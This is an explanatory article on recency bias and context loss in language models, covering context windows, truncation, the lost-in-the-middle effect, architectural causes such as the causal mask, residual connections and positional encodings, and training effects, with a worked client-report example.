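# Recency bias and context loss in language model outputs

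## What a model's context is and the ways it can be lost

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text it already has. That text, called the model's context, consists of all the instructions, documents, and earlier messages and replies that the model can read when it answers. Context loss is any failure to apply information from earlier in the task. One possible cause is recency bias, a tendency to give the latest part of the context more weight than its relevance warrants. In office work, for example, a model with this bias may handle someone's latest request properly but break a rule that the same person set an hour earlier.

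In an invented example, an analyst asks a model to write a report for a client, with all figures in euros and one of the client's subsidiaries left out. The first draft follows both instructions. The analyst and the model then revise the wording and charts. Ten messages after the opening request, the analyst asks for a shorter final section. The new draft shortens the section and keeps the figures in euros, but it includes the subsidiary, and nothing in the draft marks the change.

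### Tokens, turns and the window

Software splits text into tokens before a model reads it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, describes tokens as atomic units such as a word or a piece of a word. The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can read at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for Claude developers, lists what fills the window: every message, attached documents and images, tool results, tool descriptions, and the answer itself, including any reasoning the model writes first.

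Context windows have grown. Developers often trained earlier models with windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens, according to *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. The client report and the messages around it would fit into such a window many times over. If the exclusion rule went missing from the context, the software around the model is a more likely cause than the size of the window.

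That software presents a conversation to the model as a list of messages, or turns, each labeled with its source. In OpenAI's scheme the source can be OpenAI, the developer of the application, the user, the model or a tool. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider or the developer places before the conversation, and users often don't see it. A firm that always reports in euros might put that rule there. The analyst's instruction to exclude one subsidiary is in an ordinary user message. Both are standing instructions, which are rules that someone gives once and intends to apply for the rest of the task.

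### Rereading instead of remembering

OpenAI's *Conversation state*, another developers' guide, describes each request as "independent and stateless", meaning that nothing carries over from one reply to the next unless software supplies it again. When the analyst asks for a shorter final section, the application normally sends the opening request, the drafts, the messages in between and the new sentence, and the model processes them all as one long text. A developer can have OpenAI store the conversation instead of resending it, but the company still bills all the earlier tokens as input on every turn. Caching, in which a provider reuses work on text that has not changed, lowers the price, but Anthropic points out that the cached tokens still take up room in the window.

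A mechanism called attention connects one passage of that long text to another. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) describes it as a kind of lookup. For each token, the network computes a query, compares it with a key for every earlier token, and takes in a blend of those tokens' contents, weighted by how well the keys match. A restriction called the causal mask lets a token draw only on tokens that came before it, as MIT News explains in *Unpacking the bias of large language models*. The model can therefore draw on the analyst's exclusion rule at every step of the new draft, as long as the rule is in the transcript, but it may give the rule little weight.

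*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) measured how much models depend on going back to the original words. The study tested eight models on dialogues in which the model must turn a user's stated wishes into a database query. At the place where the user stated an exact value, such as a name or a time, a simple classifier could recover that value from the network's internal activity with 96 to 99 percent accuracy. Three turns later, just before the model acted, accuracy on the same test was 18 to 31 percent. When the researchers blocked later positions from attending to the original passage, the models' accuracy in choosing the right value fell from a range of 47 to 61 percent to a range of 20 to 24 percent. Blocking other passages of the same length had almost no effect. At the point of action, the networks still carried a readable record of which kinds of constraint were active, but they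 mostly had to retrieve the details from the user's original words.

### Three losses that look alike

The analyst sees only that the subsidiary is back in the draft. One possible cause is that the instruction to exclude it is no longer in the context. Software trims long histories to fit the context window or to save money. Google's *Manage application history* describes a simple method, a sliding window that keeps only the latest turns, such as the last five user messages and their replies. If the analyst and the model alternate messages, the request for a shorter section is the analyst's sixth message, so a window of five has just dropped the opening brief. The model might still use euros, because any later draft still in the window shows its figures in euros, but those drafts don't show that the subsidiary was left out on purpose. Software can also replace older messages with a summary,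 which is called compaction, and the summary may omit the instruction.

Whether users notice that text has been lost depends on the product. Anthropic's system returns an error when a developer sends an overlong input directly to a Claude model, whereas a chat interface can discard the oldest text first. OpenAI says that ChatGPT shortens overlong conversations by favouring the newest and most relevant information, and that users may not know which parts are still available to the model.

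Silent truncation can also remove the end of the input. *Stan* (2026) describes a case involving Stan, a language-model assistant for a thermodynamics course. Its developers passed lecture transcripts of about 13,000 tokens to a model through Ollama, a program for running models locally, whose default context window was 2,048 tokens. The model received only about the first 15 percent of each lecture and returned plausible anecdotes and analogies that had little to do with the lecture, with no warning. The only outward sign was that each analysis took about two seconds, compared with about sixty for the full text. Increasing the window size fixed the problem.

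The instruction may instead be in the context and go unused. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, looked for this in agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools. They took 30 failed runs of GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks and checked whether the information needed for each failed action was already in the context. It was there in 20 of the 30 failures on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and in 10 of the 30 on AppWorld, where an agent works across everyday applications such as email and shopping. In another 8 failures on ALFWorld and 11 on AppWorld, the agent had never gathered the information, which does not count as context loss. For example, one agent told to delete a payment card everywhere deleted it in a single application and did not look in the others. The proportions are rough, because the samples are small and a script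 and another language model labelled the failures. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the information is far from the action or buried in long, noisy text. Both conditions could apply to a one-line instruction to leave something out, if several full drafts follow it.

Or a later message may override the instruction. Suppose the analyst asked halfway through how the subsidiary's revenue compared with last year's. The model's next draft might cover the subsidiary again, as if the question had brought it back into scope. The request for a shorter section could also replace the original brief.

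A correction adds to the context without erasing the earlier statement, because the causal mask prevents later text from changing what the network computed for an earlier passage. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested the consequences with 200 short items in which one sentence gives a value, such as Thursday for a meeting, and a later one corrects it. In eight of nine models, the withdrawn value still shifted later predictions toward itself, compared with a control in which Thursday belonged to another event. The shift was 0.6 to 2.3 nats (a logarithmic unit), or a factor of roughly 1.8 to 10. Dokme and Heck found something similar over several turns. Right after a user changed a value, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, that advantage had disappeared in four models, and the other four depended more on the old mention.

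Removal is the easiest of these causes to confirm, since a developer can inspect what the application sent. Telling an unused instruction from an overridden one is much harder. *EchoChain* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants that users can interrupt mid-speech, includes a case similar to the client report. After a first interruption, the assistant gives times in two time zones, as the user required, but after another interruption it drops the second zone without saying so. *EchoChain* labels this pattern "interruption amnesia", which suggests forgetting, but the behaviour is equally consistent with an interruption that overrode the rule.

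Even with access to a network's internals, researchers can determine how context was lost in only some cases, and an analyst who sees only the chat has far less evidence. Dokme and Heck examined 687 constraints that one model, Qwen-7B, had left out of its queries. In 230 cases, the internal signals gave no sign that the constraint was active. In 197, the constraint registered and the model did not lean toward a wrong value. In 38, the model favoured a competing value. The remaining 222, about a third, fitted none of these categories.

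### Recency, primacy and the middle

Primacy bias, the counterpart of recency bias, gives the earliest part of the context more weight than its relevance warrants. Liu and colleagues found both biases in the models they tested, which used material at either end of the input better than material in the middle. Researchers now call this pattern "lost in the middle", after the paper's title. MIT News gives the example of a lawyer who uses a model to search a 30-page affidavit and is more likely to get the right passage if it is on the first or last pages. By the same logic, a model may use a rule in the analyst's opening message better than one the analyst adds halfway through the conversation.

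Models differ in which part of a prompt they favour. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) placed a repeated token among random ones, so that meaning could not explain any preference. A Mistral model tended to favour the end of the prompt, and Falcon-Mamba the beginning. A Gemma model's preference moved from the middle to the end as the number of repetitions grew.

The U-shape resembles what Hermann Ebbinghaus named the serial-position effect, people's tendency to recall the first and last items of a list best and the middle ones worst. One proposed reason for the advantage of the first items is that people rehearse them more and so store them better in long-term memory. A model does not rehearse its transcript, which stays word for word the same until software changes it. The resemblance is one of shape, and it does not always appear. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1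 lists of 12 words, and it recognised every studied word at every position. This is weak evidence against the parallel, because recognition tests flatten the curve in people too, and a perfect score cannot show differences between positions.

In their longer test, which is more informative, GPT-4.1 answered a long run of questions in a single context, and its accuracy fell from 91 to 67 percent. It still recognised nearly all the pairs it had studied, but the rate at which it accepted false combinations of familiar items rose from 13 to 65 percent. At least in that task, the growing context made the model confuse items more than forget them.

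Recency bias here means a bias of position, but "recency" can also refer to dates. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, asked seven models to rank search results, then added invented publication dates to the same passages and asked again. The lowest-ranked of the 100 passages got the newest date, 2025, and the top one got 1926. Every model moved newer-looking passages up, and one passage jumped 95 places. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the preference may not be general. *FRESCO* (2026), a benchmark of ranking systems on facts that change over time, reports that these systems often prefer obsolete passages that are rich in relevant content. In a chat, the latest message is both last in position and newest in time, but in a stack of documents, the last one may be the oldest.

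### When the latest message should win

Following the latest message is often right, because people correct themselves and change their minds. Under OpenAI's rule, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same authority if it contradicts the earlier one, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. When it is hard to tell a follow-up from a change of subject, the model should lean toward assuming that the earlier context still matters.

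Under that rule, the analyst's two earlier instructions still apply. The request for a shorter final section conflicts with neither the instruction to use euros nor the one to exclude the subsidiary, so the draft that restores the subsidiary is wrong. If the analyst had added "and put the subsidiary back in", the same draft would be correct, and leaving the subsidiary out would be the error. *EchoChain* calls this opposite error "contextual inertia" and illustrates it with an assistant that acknowledges a user's new restriction on caffeine, then recommends a caffeinated drink.

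Recency bias can therefore occur only where an earlier requirement still applies, so a test that just counts how often a model follows the latest message cannot measure it. Someone first has to decide which requirements still apply, and that is not always obvious. If the analyst had asked for a shorter final section "covering the whole group", careful human colleagues might disagree about whether the subsidiary was now included, and it would be sensible to ask the analyst.

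## How the network's design favours the start and end of the input

Some of a model's preference for the start and end of its input exists before training begins, though the text it learns from may also contribute. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of similar layers. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers, and BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, has 70. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer updates that vector. Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. After the last layer, the network predicts the next token from the vector at the final position.

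In the client report, the instruction to leave out a subsidiary can therefore affect the next word of the draft only if attention carries information from it to the final position. How much information reaches that position from each part of the transcript depends on the causal mask, residual connections, positional encodings and layer normalisation.

### The causal mask pulls toward the start

The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so every later token in a prompt can attend to the first one, while no earlier token can attend to the last. In a single layer this gives no position an advantage, because the final token can attend to the whole prompt. In a deeper network it favours early tokens. By the second layer, the tokens in the middle of the prompt already contain some of the first token's content, so the final token receives that content both directly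 and through each token in between, whereas a late token's content has few such indirect routes.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, treated the mask as a graph, with an arrow from each token to every token that can draw on it, and followed the paths through many layers. They proved that in a network made only of attention layers, the share of every token's content that comes from the first token approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. The share that comes from a later token, at position j, is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t after t layers, where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. This bound shrinks exponentially with depth, and faster for later tokens.

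The proof assumes that the network's weights stay within fixed bounds, but nothing about what the words mean. It relies on the fact that softmax, the function that turns matching scores into attention weights, never produces a weight of exactly zero. Each layer therefore passes on a little information from the first token, and these amounts accumulate.

Limiting how far back each layer can reach slows this drift but doesn't stop it. Some models use sliding-window attention, in which each token draws only on nearby tokens. (This happens inside the network and is separate from software that drops old messages.) Wu and colleagues showed that content still eventually concentrates on the first token, because it can pass from one window to the next. With a window of 128 tokens, content moves at most 127 positions per layer, so it takes 33 layers to get from the first to the last of 4,096 tokens.

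The theorem predicts only primacy bias. But Liu and colleagues found that real models also use the end of their input well. Even very deep models do not depend on the first token alone. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) credits Wu and colleagues with identifying this mismatch as an open problem.

### Residual connections pull toward the end

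A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so attention adjusts a token's vector instead of replacing it. Part of the final token's original content therefore reaches the final layer's output without passing through attention. Wu and colleagues' theorem does not include residual connections.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, put it into a very simple model. In a network with random weights, the matching scores between tokens are all close to zero, so each token takes an even average of itself and everything before it. A matrix M describes one such layer. Row i holds the weights that the token at position i uses: 1/i for each position up to i, and 0 for later positions. To represent H layers, Chowdhury multiplies M by itself H times, and the bottom row of the result gives each position's influence on the final token. With residual connections, the matrix for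 one layer becomes

N = (1 − α)I + αM

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged, and α is the share of the new vector that comes from attention.

A two-layer network with a four-token prompt shows the effect. Without residual connections, the first layer leaves token 1 as it was and turns each later token into an even mix of itself and all the tokens before it. In the second layer, token 4 becomes the average of those four results. Token 1 contributes (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 0.52, of that average, and token 4 contributes (1/4)/4, or 0.06.

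With α at 0.5, half of each vector bypasses attention at each layer. A quarter of token 4's final vector has bypassed attention twice and is entirely token 4's own content. Half has passed through attention once and comes equally from the four tokens. The remaining quarter has passed through attention twice and is distributed as in the network without residual connections. Token 4's total share is 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.016, or 0.39, the largest of the four.

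| Layers | α | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (no residual) | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

For ten layers, the same formula gives nearly all the influence to the first token if α stays at 0.5, much as in Wu and colleagues' theorem. If α is 0.1, the last token again has the most influence and the first token comes second. A residual connection therefore preserves the influence of recent text in a deep network only if attention changes each vector only slightly in each layer.

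For long prompts, Chowdhury replaces the matrices with a formula for the density of influence at x, the position as a fraction of the prompt's length. Without residual connections, the density after H layers is (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!. With one layer, the density is 1 everywhere. With two layers, text a tenth of the way into the prompt has 2.3 times the average influence, text at the halfway point 0.69 times, and text nine-tenths of the way in 0.11 times. With four layers, the figures are 2.0, 0.06 and 0.0002. Residual connections add a spike of size (1 − α)^H at the last token. They also create mixed routes, which pass through attention at some layers and skip it at others. These routes raise the influence of the middle somewhat, but it remains lower than at the ends.

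### Positional encodings pull toward the end

Apart from the mask, attention compares the contents of tokens regardless of their order, so most transformers add a positional encoding. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) lowers the matching score between two tokens by a fixed amount for each token of distance between them. RoPE (rotary position embedding) rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens.

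ALiBi favours recent text by construction. If two tokens match equally well, the one ten positions further back gets about 0.03 percent of the other's weight at m = 0.8, the value Wu and colleagues used in their experiments. RoPE favours recent text much less strongly. Wu and colleagues analysed the parts of the query and key that rotate most slowly, since earlier research suggests that models mostly use those. They derived a decay that depends on the square of the distance multiplied by a tiny angle, about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. At that angle, the derivation holds only for prompts of up to about 31,000 tokens, a small part of a million-token window.

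Adding layers counteracts both position encodings, because each layer's causal mask adds to the influence of early text. Under ALiBi, the most influential position is about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back, where t is the number of layers and m is the slope of ALiBi's distance penalty. With m at 0.8, that is 8 tokens back for 10 layers and 20 tokens back for 24 layers. A larger m moves this position closer to the end of the input.

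Wu and colleagues tested these predictions in small trained networks. Each network read eight labelled items, then labelled a ninth by finding its match among them. In the training data, the match was equally likely to be at any position, so the network had no reason to prefer one. The researchers then swapped the positions of two items and compared accuracy. Deeper networks favoured earlier items under every position encoding. An ALiBi-style penalty reduced that preference more than RoPE did.

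### Layer normalisation may also pull toward the end

Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size. In *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that this favours recent tokens, even though it works on one token at a time. According to Herasimchyk and colleagues, Kim and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer with very long vectors and showed that normalisation biases the second layer's attention scores towards recent tokens, even when the network has residual connections.

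Chowdhury leaves normalisation out of the matrix model, reasoning that it rescales every position alike in an untrained network. Both arguments can be right, because Kim and colleagues' result is about attention scores in one layer, while Chowdhury's is about each position's influence on the output of the whole stack. A preference in the second layer could grow or disappear in the layers above it.

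### Networks before and after training

Chowdhury tested the matrix model on Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model with 24 layers, using randomly set weights. Chowdhury measured the influence of each position by how much the output changes when the input at that position changes very slightly (the norm of the Jacobian). Over 2,048 tokens, the untrained network's influence curve was U-shaped and had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the formula. Untrained versions of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which use absolute encodings and a different normalisation, also produced U-shaped curves.

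Removing RoPE from the untrained Qwen2 network left the curve almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.99. The theory predicts this because queries and keys in an untrained network point in random directions, and they remain random after RoPE rotates them. So neither training nor RoPE is necessary for a U-shaped curve. The result does not show what RoPE does after training, when the queries and keys have some structure.

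Chowdhury then compared the untrained network with the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, averaging over 200 sequences from a question-answering dataset. The U-shape remained after training and was steeper. The most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential before training, and about 1,000 times afterwards. The peak at the end had also spread from the final token to the last 10 to 15 percent of the input.

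Training also added smaller peaks. When Chowdhury joined 300-token extracts from different documents without separators, the pretrained network's curve spiked where the extracts met, but the untrained network's did not. The start of a new message in a chat might produce a similar spike, but the test did not include conversations.

Chowdhury attributes the persistent dip to how networks learn. Training adjusts a network by sending error signals backward along the same routes, so positions with little influence also receive weak signals, and the network is slow to learn to use them. In a short training run, the middle's influence did fall further relative to the end's, but the run lasted only 100 steps and used 50 documents, a tiny fraction of normal training. Another possible explanation for the dip in the fully trained model is that nearby words are usually the best guide to the next word,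 so training does little to raise the middle's influence.

### How much the residual path carries

Chowdhury's model uses the same α at every layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured a separate value, λ, for each layer of ten trained models, five with ALiBi and five with RoPE. They compared the length of a token's vector before the layer, the length of the update from attention, and the length of the result:

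λ = (result + update − before) / (2 × result)

If the vector has length 10 before the layer, the update has length 2 and the result has length 11, then λ is 3/22. This means attention supplies about 14 percent of the new vector, and the residual connection supplies the rest.

From these values they predicted how much each position influences the next token, then compared the prediction with the measured influence on three collections of text. Their error score is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a fraction of the prompt's length. The error averaged 0.09 with the measured values of λ, against 0.62 for a model with no residual connections. Fixing λ at one half, as an older method does, gave 0.60, hardly better than leaving the residual connections out. This is because ten layers at one half already give the first token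 87 percent of the influence, as the table above shows.

The prediction tests the design more strictly for the ALiBi models than for the others. For ALiBi, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the content of the text from the attention scores, so the prediction used only the mask, the distance penalty and the measured λ. In one 36-layer model, Falcon-RW-7B, the error was just 0.03. They could not do the same for RoPE, because removing the content of queries and keys also removes the rotation. The RoPE predictions instead use average attention patterns from the trained models, so they include some of what the models learned.

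These tests used prompts of 256 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the measured values still predicted best for every model, but in two of the ALiBi models the margin over a fixed value of one half was only 0.01 or 0.02.

An experiment on six of the models gives more direct evidence that the residual path matters. Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the output of attention at every layer by 0.8 or 1.2 and left the residual path unchanged. In theory, weaker attention should move influence from the first 26 positions to the last 26, and stronger attention should do the reverse. All 24 measured changes went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were less accurate. In Qwen2.5-7B, weaker attention should have raised the last 26 positions' share of influence by 5.3 percentage points, but raised it by only 2.2.

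Chowdhury objects to an earlier version of this theory because its mixing values come from trained models, which makes it partly circular as an account of what the architecture does on its own. The objection is fair if the question is where the U-shape starts, and the tests on untrained networks give better evidence on that question. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that a constant α concentrates influence on the first token as layers are added, and that in long prompts it produces a spike at the last token where trained models have a broader rise. The pretrained Qwen2 in Chowdhury's test had that broader rise. The layer-by-layer mixing values are better for predicting how a trained model behaves.

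Herasimchyk and colleagues also showed that, as the number of layers grows without limit, later tokens keep some influence only if the λ values add up to a finite total. Otherwise, the first token ends up with all of it. Ten layers at 0.1 have the same total λ as two layers at 0.5, and their rows in the table are similar.

The network's design makes a U-shaped pattern of influence likely, but what the network learns to attend to can change it. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example, with both a causal mask and a residual path, in which the last token draws almost entirely on the middle one and the middle token ends up with 84 percent of the influence. Chowdhury's description of the lost-in-the-middle pattern as "a structural inevitability" of deep transformers is therefore too strong, and the same article says that training might overcome the bias.

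### What happens from layer to layer

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured position bias at each layer of trained GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B models. They moved a ten-word window through a text one word at a time, so that every word they counted appeared once at each position. At each layer, they estimated how much the prediction of the next word depended on the vector at each position.

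In the early layers, the last two positions received 30 to 40 percent of the total weight, where an even spread would give them 20 percent. Their share rose with every layer, and by the final layer nearly all the weight was on the last word. The first two positions had their largest share in the early layers, above 25 percent in Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo. The pattern was almost the same when the researchers scrambled the words, with correlations above 0.99, so it did not depend on the text making sense. In windows of 50 words, the dip in the middle was clearer.

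This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that depth favours the start because the two studies measure different things. Wu and colleagues trace where content originally came from, while Rahimi and colleagues measure which position holds the useful information at a given layer. If the fifth layer copies part of the analyst's exclusion rule into the vector at the final position, Rahimi and colleagues' method from then on counts that information as belonging to the final position, even though it came from the opening message.

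The method has to give the last position nearly all the credit at the final layer, because the network predicts from that position's vector alone. The steady rise in recency therefore shows information gathering at the end of the input and is not evidence that deeper layers make little use of the beginning.

The effect of position also depended on the type of word. Words such as "the" and "of" mattered more when they were close to the prediction, while content words such as nouns and verbs kept more of their importance at the start of the window. Averaging importance over all words at each position hides this difference.

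### Comparing the explanations

Positional encoding does matter once a model is trained. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) tested Llama and GPT-J on classification tasks with a few labelled examples in the prompt, and found that accuracy depended on the order of the examples. The researchers then reduced position's contribution to the attention score in the attention units that pick up labels from the examples. Accuracy varied less with order on all five datasets in both models. Its standard deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.15 for Llama on a set of Amazon reviews, but only from 0.41 to 0.40 for GPT-J on one dataset.

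Chowdhury argues that adjusting RoPE treats only a symptom, but the supporting tests removed RoPE only from an untrained network. Positional encoding had partial effects on the trained networks in Wu and colleagues' experiments and in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, and much of the variation in Llama and GPT-J remained.

Recency can also build up without positional encoding in every layer. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) examined networks that combine sliding-window layers with full attention layers without positional encoding. Recency in their internal vectors increased smoothly from one sliding-window layer to the next, by similar amounts in networks of 120 million and 350 million parameters. Window size clearly affected the pattern, although the researchers could not fully isolate its causal role.

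There is stronger evidence that the residual path explains recency bias in the output than that layer normalisation does. Chowdhury's formula contains no normalisation and still matches the curve of an untrained network. In trained models, changing the balance between attention and the residual path moved influence in the direction Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted. Their ALiBi predictions had no separate term for normalisation and were also close to the measured curves.

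That evidence does not rule out an effect of normalisation. All the trained models used normalisation, so it could have affected the vector lengths from which Herasimchyk and colleagues calculated λ. ALiBi's bias towards recent text could also hide a smaller effect of normalisation. Neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues ran a direct test, which would alter normalisation while keeping the residual path fixed, then measure each position's influence on the output.

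### Why influence is not accuracy

Most of these studies measure how much the output changes when the input at some position changes, not whether the output is correct. The analyst's opening message might strongly influence the new draft's tone and length even if the subsidiary still appears in it. Many models also give the first token a large attention weight regardless of what it is, an effect researchers call an attention sink. That weight need not reflect any instruction.

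The model can also correctly use a fact in a position that has little influence on average. Researchers isolate the effect of position by averaging over many unrelated texts. In a real conversation the content matters too, so an exclusion rule halfway through the transcript could get a high attention weight just as the model is about to name the subsidiary, because the rule contains the same name.

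Chowdhury therefore says that the influence measure does not directly show how accurately a model retrieves information, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to lost-in-the-middle errors for future work. To establish that connection, researchers need to change a position's influence and see whether accuracy changes too. The test on Llama and GPT-J did this for the order of examples in short classification prompts. Dokme and Heck did something similar for a single passage. When they blocked attention to a user's original words, accuracy fell.

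The influence measurements also cover open models, since researchers need access to a network's internals to make them. The inputs were short. The longest prompts in the tests by Chowdhury and by Herasimchyk and colleagues had 2,048 tokens, about 1/500 of a million-token window.

Influence peaks at the final token, and while a model is writing, that is the token it has just produced, not part of the user's latest message. Once the new draft is 2,000 tokens long, the analyst's request for a shorter final section is 2,000 tokens back. The residual path therefore helps to explain why a model continues in line with its last few sentences, but it is a much weaker explanation for why a model follows the newest instruction and drops an older one.

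## What training adds to the pull of recent text

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of web pages, books, articles and code. At every position in a text, the network gives each possible next token a probability, and the training software adjusts the network's weights to make the token that follows more likely. This procedure does not specify which part of the earlier text the network should use.

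### Why next-word prediction favours nearby text

The most recent words are usually the most useful for predicting the next one. After "revenue at the subsidiary fell by four", the word "percent" is likely to come next regardless of what is on the first page of the document. Distant text matters at some positions, such as when a name from page one reappears on page nine, but a network that attends mainly to recent tokens will predict well at most positions.

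Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023), in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, argue that models learn to favor recent text in pretraining and keep doing so in tasks where it doesn't help. If a user supplies 100 documents and a question, the answer could be in any of them, but the model still tends to attend more to the last ones.

Measurements of attention fit this account. In *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) averaged the attention weights of Qwen2.5-7B and a long-context version of Llama-3-8B over Wikipedia text, and found markedly higher weights on the current token and its near neighbours. But both models use RoPE, which also favours nearby tokens, so we can't tell from these averages how much of the preference comes from training.

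Comparing the same network before and after training is more informative. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave models two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written passage, and measured how much the internal vectors still differed t tokens into the passage. Since the passages were identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), so a larger α means that the prompt's influence fades faster. In layer 11 of Pythia-160m, a small open model with 12 layers, α was 0.36 before training and 0.66 after. Each tenfold increase in distance therefore reduced the difference to 44 percent of its previous size before training and 22 percent after.

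As the context grows, a prompt of fixed length makes up a smaller share of it, so later tokens receive less information directly from the prompt. In an untrained network, indirect routes through the tokens in between partly offset this. Xiang found that training suppressed those routes within about the first billion tokens.

Part of the faster fading comes from averaging over passages in Xiang's main measure. In trained models, the direction of the difference depends more on the passage, so some of the differences cancel out in the average. A measure without this cancellation gave an α of 0.52 to 0.57 in the deeper layers of Pythia-160m, still above the untrained values of about 0.36 to 0.41.

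These tests used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and passages of up to about 2,000 tokens. They also held the later text fixed, whereas in a real conversation the model's own replies can carry an instruction forward, as the drafts of the client report do for the euro rule.

### Training models to recall early or late items

If training demands shape position bias, changing them should change the bias. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* by training GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from random weights on memory tasks from psychology. The training data consisted of lists of 64 random nouns, with no ordinary text.

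In the free recall task, a model had to output the whole list of nouns in any order, so every position mattered equally. In the running span task, a cue after the list gave a number from 1 to 7, and the model had to output that many of the final nouns. Every example required the last noun, fewer required the six before it, and none required the first 57. In a third condition, the models had to do both tasks for each list.

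| Training task | Items required | GPT-2 Small and Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | All 64 equally | Near-perfect recall, starting from the beginning | Near-perfect recall, starting from the beginning |
| Running span | The last 1 to 7 | Better recall closer to the end | Better recall closer to the end |
| Both | All 64, plus the last 1 to 7 again | U-shaped recall of the full list | Near-perfect recall, starting from either end |

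The primacy effect in free recall mostly reflected where in the list the models started, since they recalled nearly everything. The recency effect in running span reflected what the task rewarded, because a model could ignore the first 57 nouns and lose nothing. The combined condition gives the best evidence that extra practice on the final items carried over to another task. The GPT-2 models in that condition showed a U-shape when they tried to recall the full list, even though every noun counts equally in that task.

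Salvatore and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task closer to next-word prediction, in which the model was given a few consecutive symbols from a list and had to supply the ones that came next. With a mixture of questions spread evenly across the list and questions weighted toward its end, the GPT-2 models again produced a clear U-shape, and Llama produced a much shallower one.

The network's design still mattered. A recurrent network, which reads a list in order, also showed primacy after free recall training. T5, whose encoder can read the list in both directions, recalled all positions about equally well and was about equally likely to start its recall at any position. Free recall training, which gives every item on the list equal weight, therefore led to primacy only in the networks that process text in one direction.

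Salvatore and colleagues describe the U-shape as an optimal adaptation to mixed demands, given the limits of the architecture. The experiments support adaptation, because the same network produced different curves after different training. "Optimal" is harder to defend for large models, since Llama met the same demands with almost no errors. The U-shape in GPT-2 looks more like a compromise that a more capable network can avoid.

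The experiments also don't show that mixed demands caused the U-shape in commercial models. Showing that would require estimating how often recalling distant text helps a model predict ordinary training text, and untrained networks already have a U-shaped pattern of influence.

### Attention sorting and what followed it

In 2023, Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed a way around the learned preference that required no retraining. They wrote 990 questions about invented people. A language model generated the people's short biographies, so no model could have learned the answers in training. For each question, they hid the relevant biography among others. A context of 30,000 tokens held about 180 biographies. All seven models they tested were less accurate at that length, or at their maximum length if that was shorter, than at 1,000 tokens.

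Three of the open models gave documents near the end more attention. But they also gave the relevant document much more attention than an irrelevant one in the same position, even when they failed to use it in the answer. Attention sorting makes use of this difference:

1. Give the model the documents and the question, and let it generate one token.
2. Add up the attention that each document received, averaged across the network.
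3. Reorder the documents so that the one with the most attention comes last.
4. Repeat if necessary, then generate the full answer from the reordered documents.

Repeating the procedure helps because a relevant document near the start may move only as far as the middle in the first round. A Llama-2 model already tuned for long question answering gained little after the second round, when its accuracy matched that of Claude 2, then a leading commercial model. Two other open models kept improving for up to five rounds, and their accuracy at 30,000 tokens more than doubled.

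This success shows that position was hurting the models' performance, but not where the preference came from. Peysakhovich and Lerer called the preference "likely learned" and acknowledged that RoPE might contribute, but they did not test an untrained network.

The method also requires documents that make sense in any order, and messages in a conversation usually don't. Moving the analyst's opening brief to the end would make it look like the newest instruction, and it could override later changes the analyst wanted.

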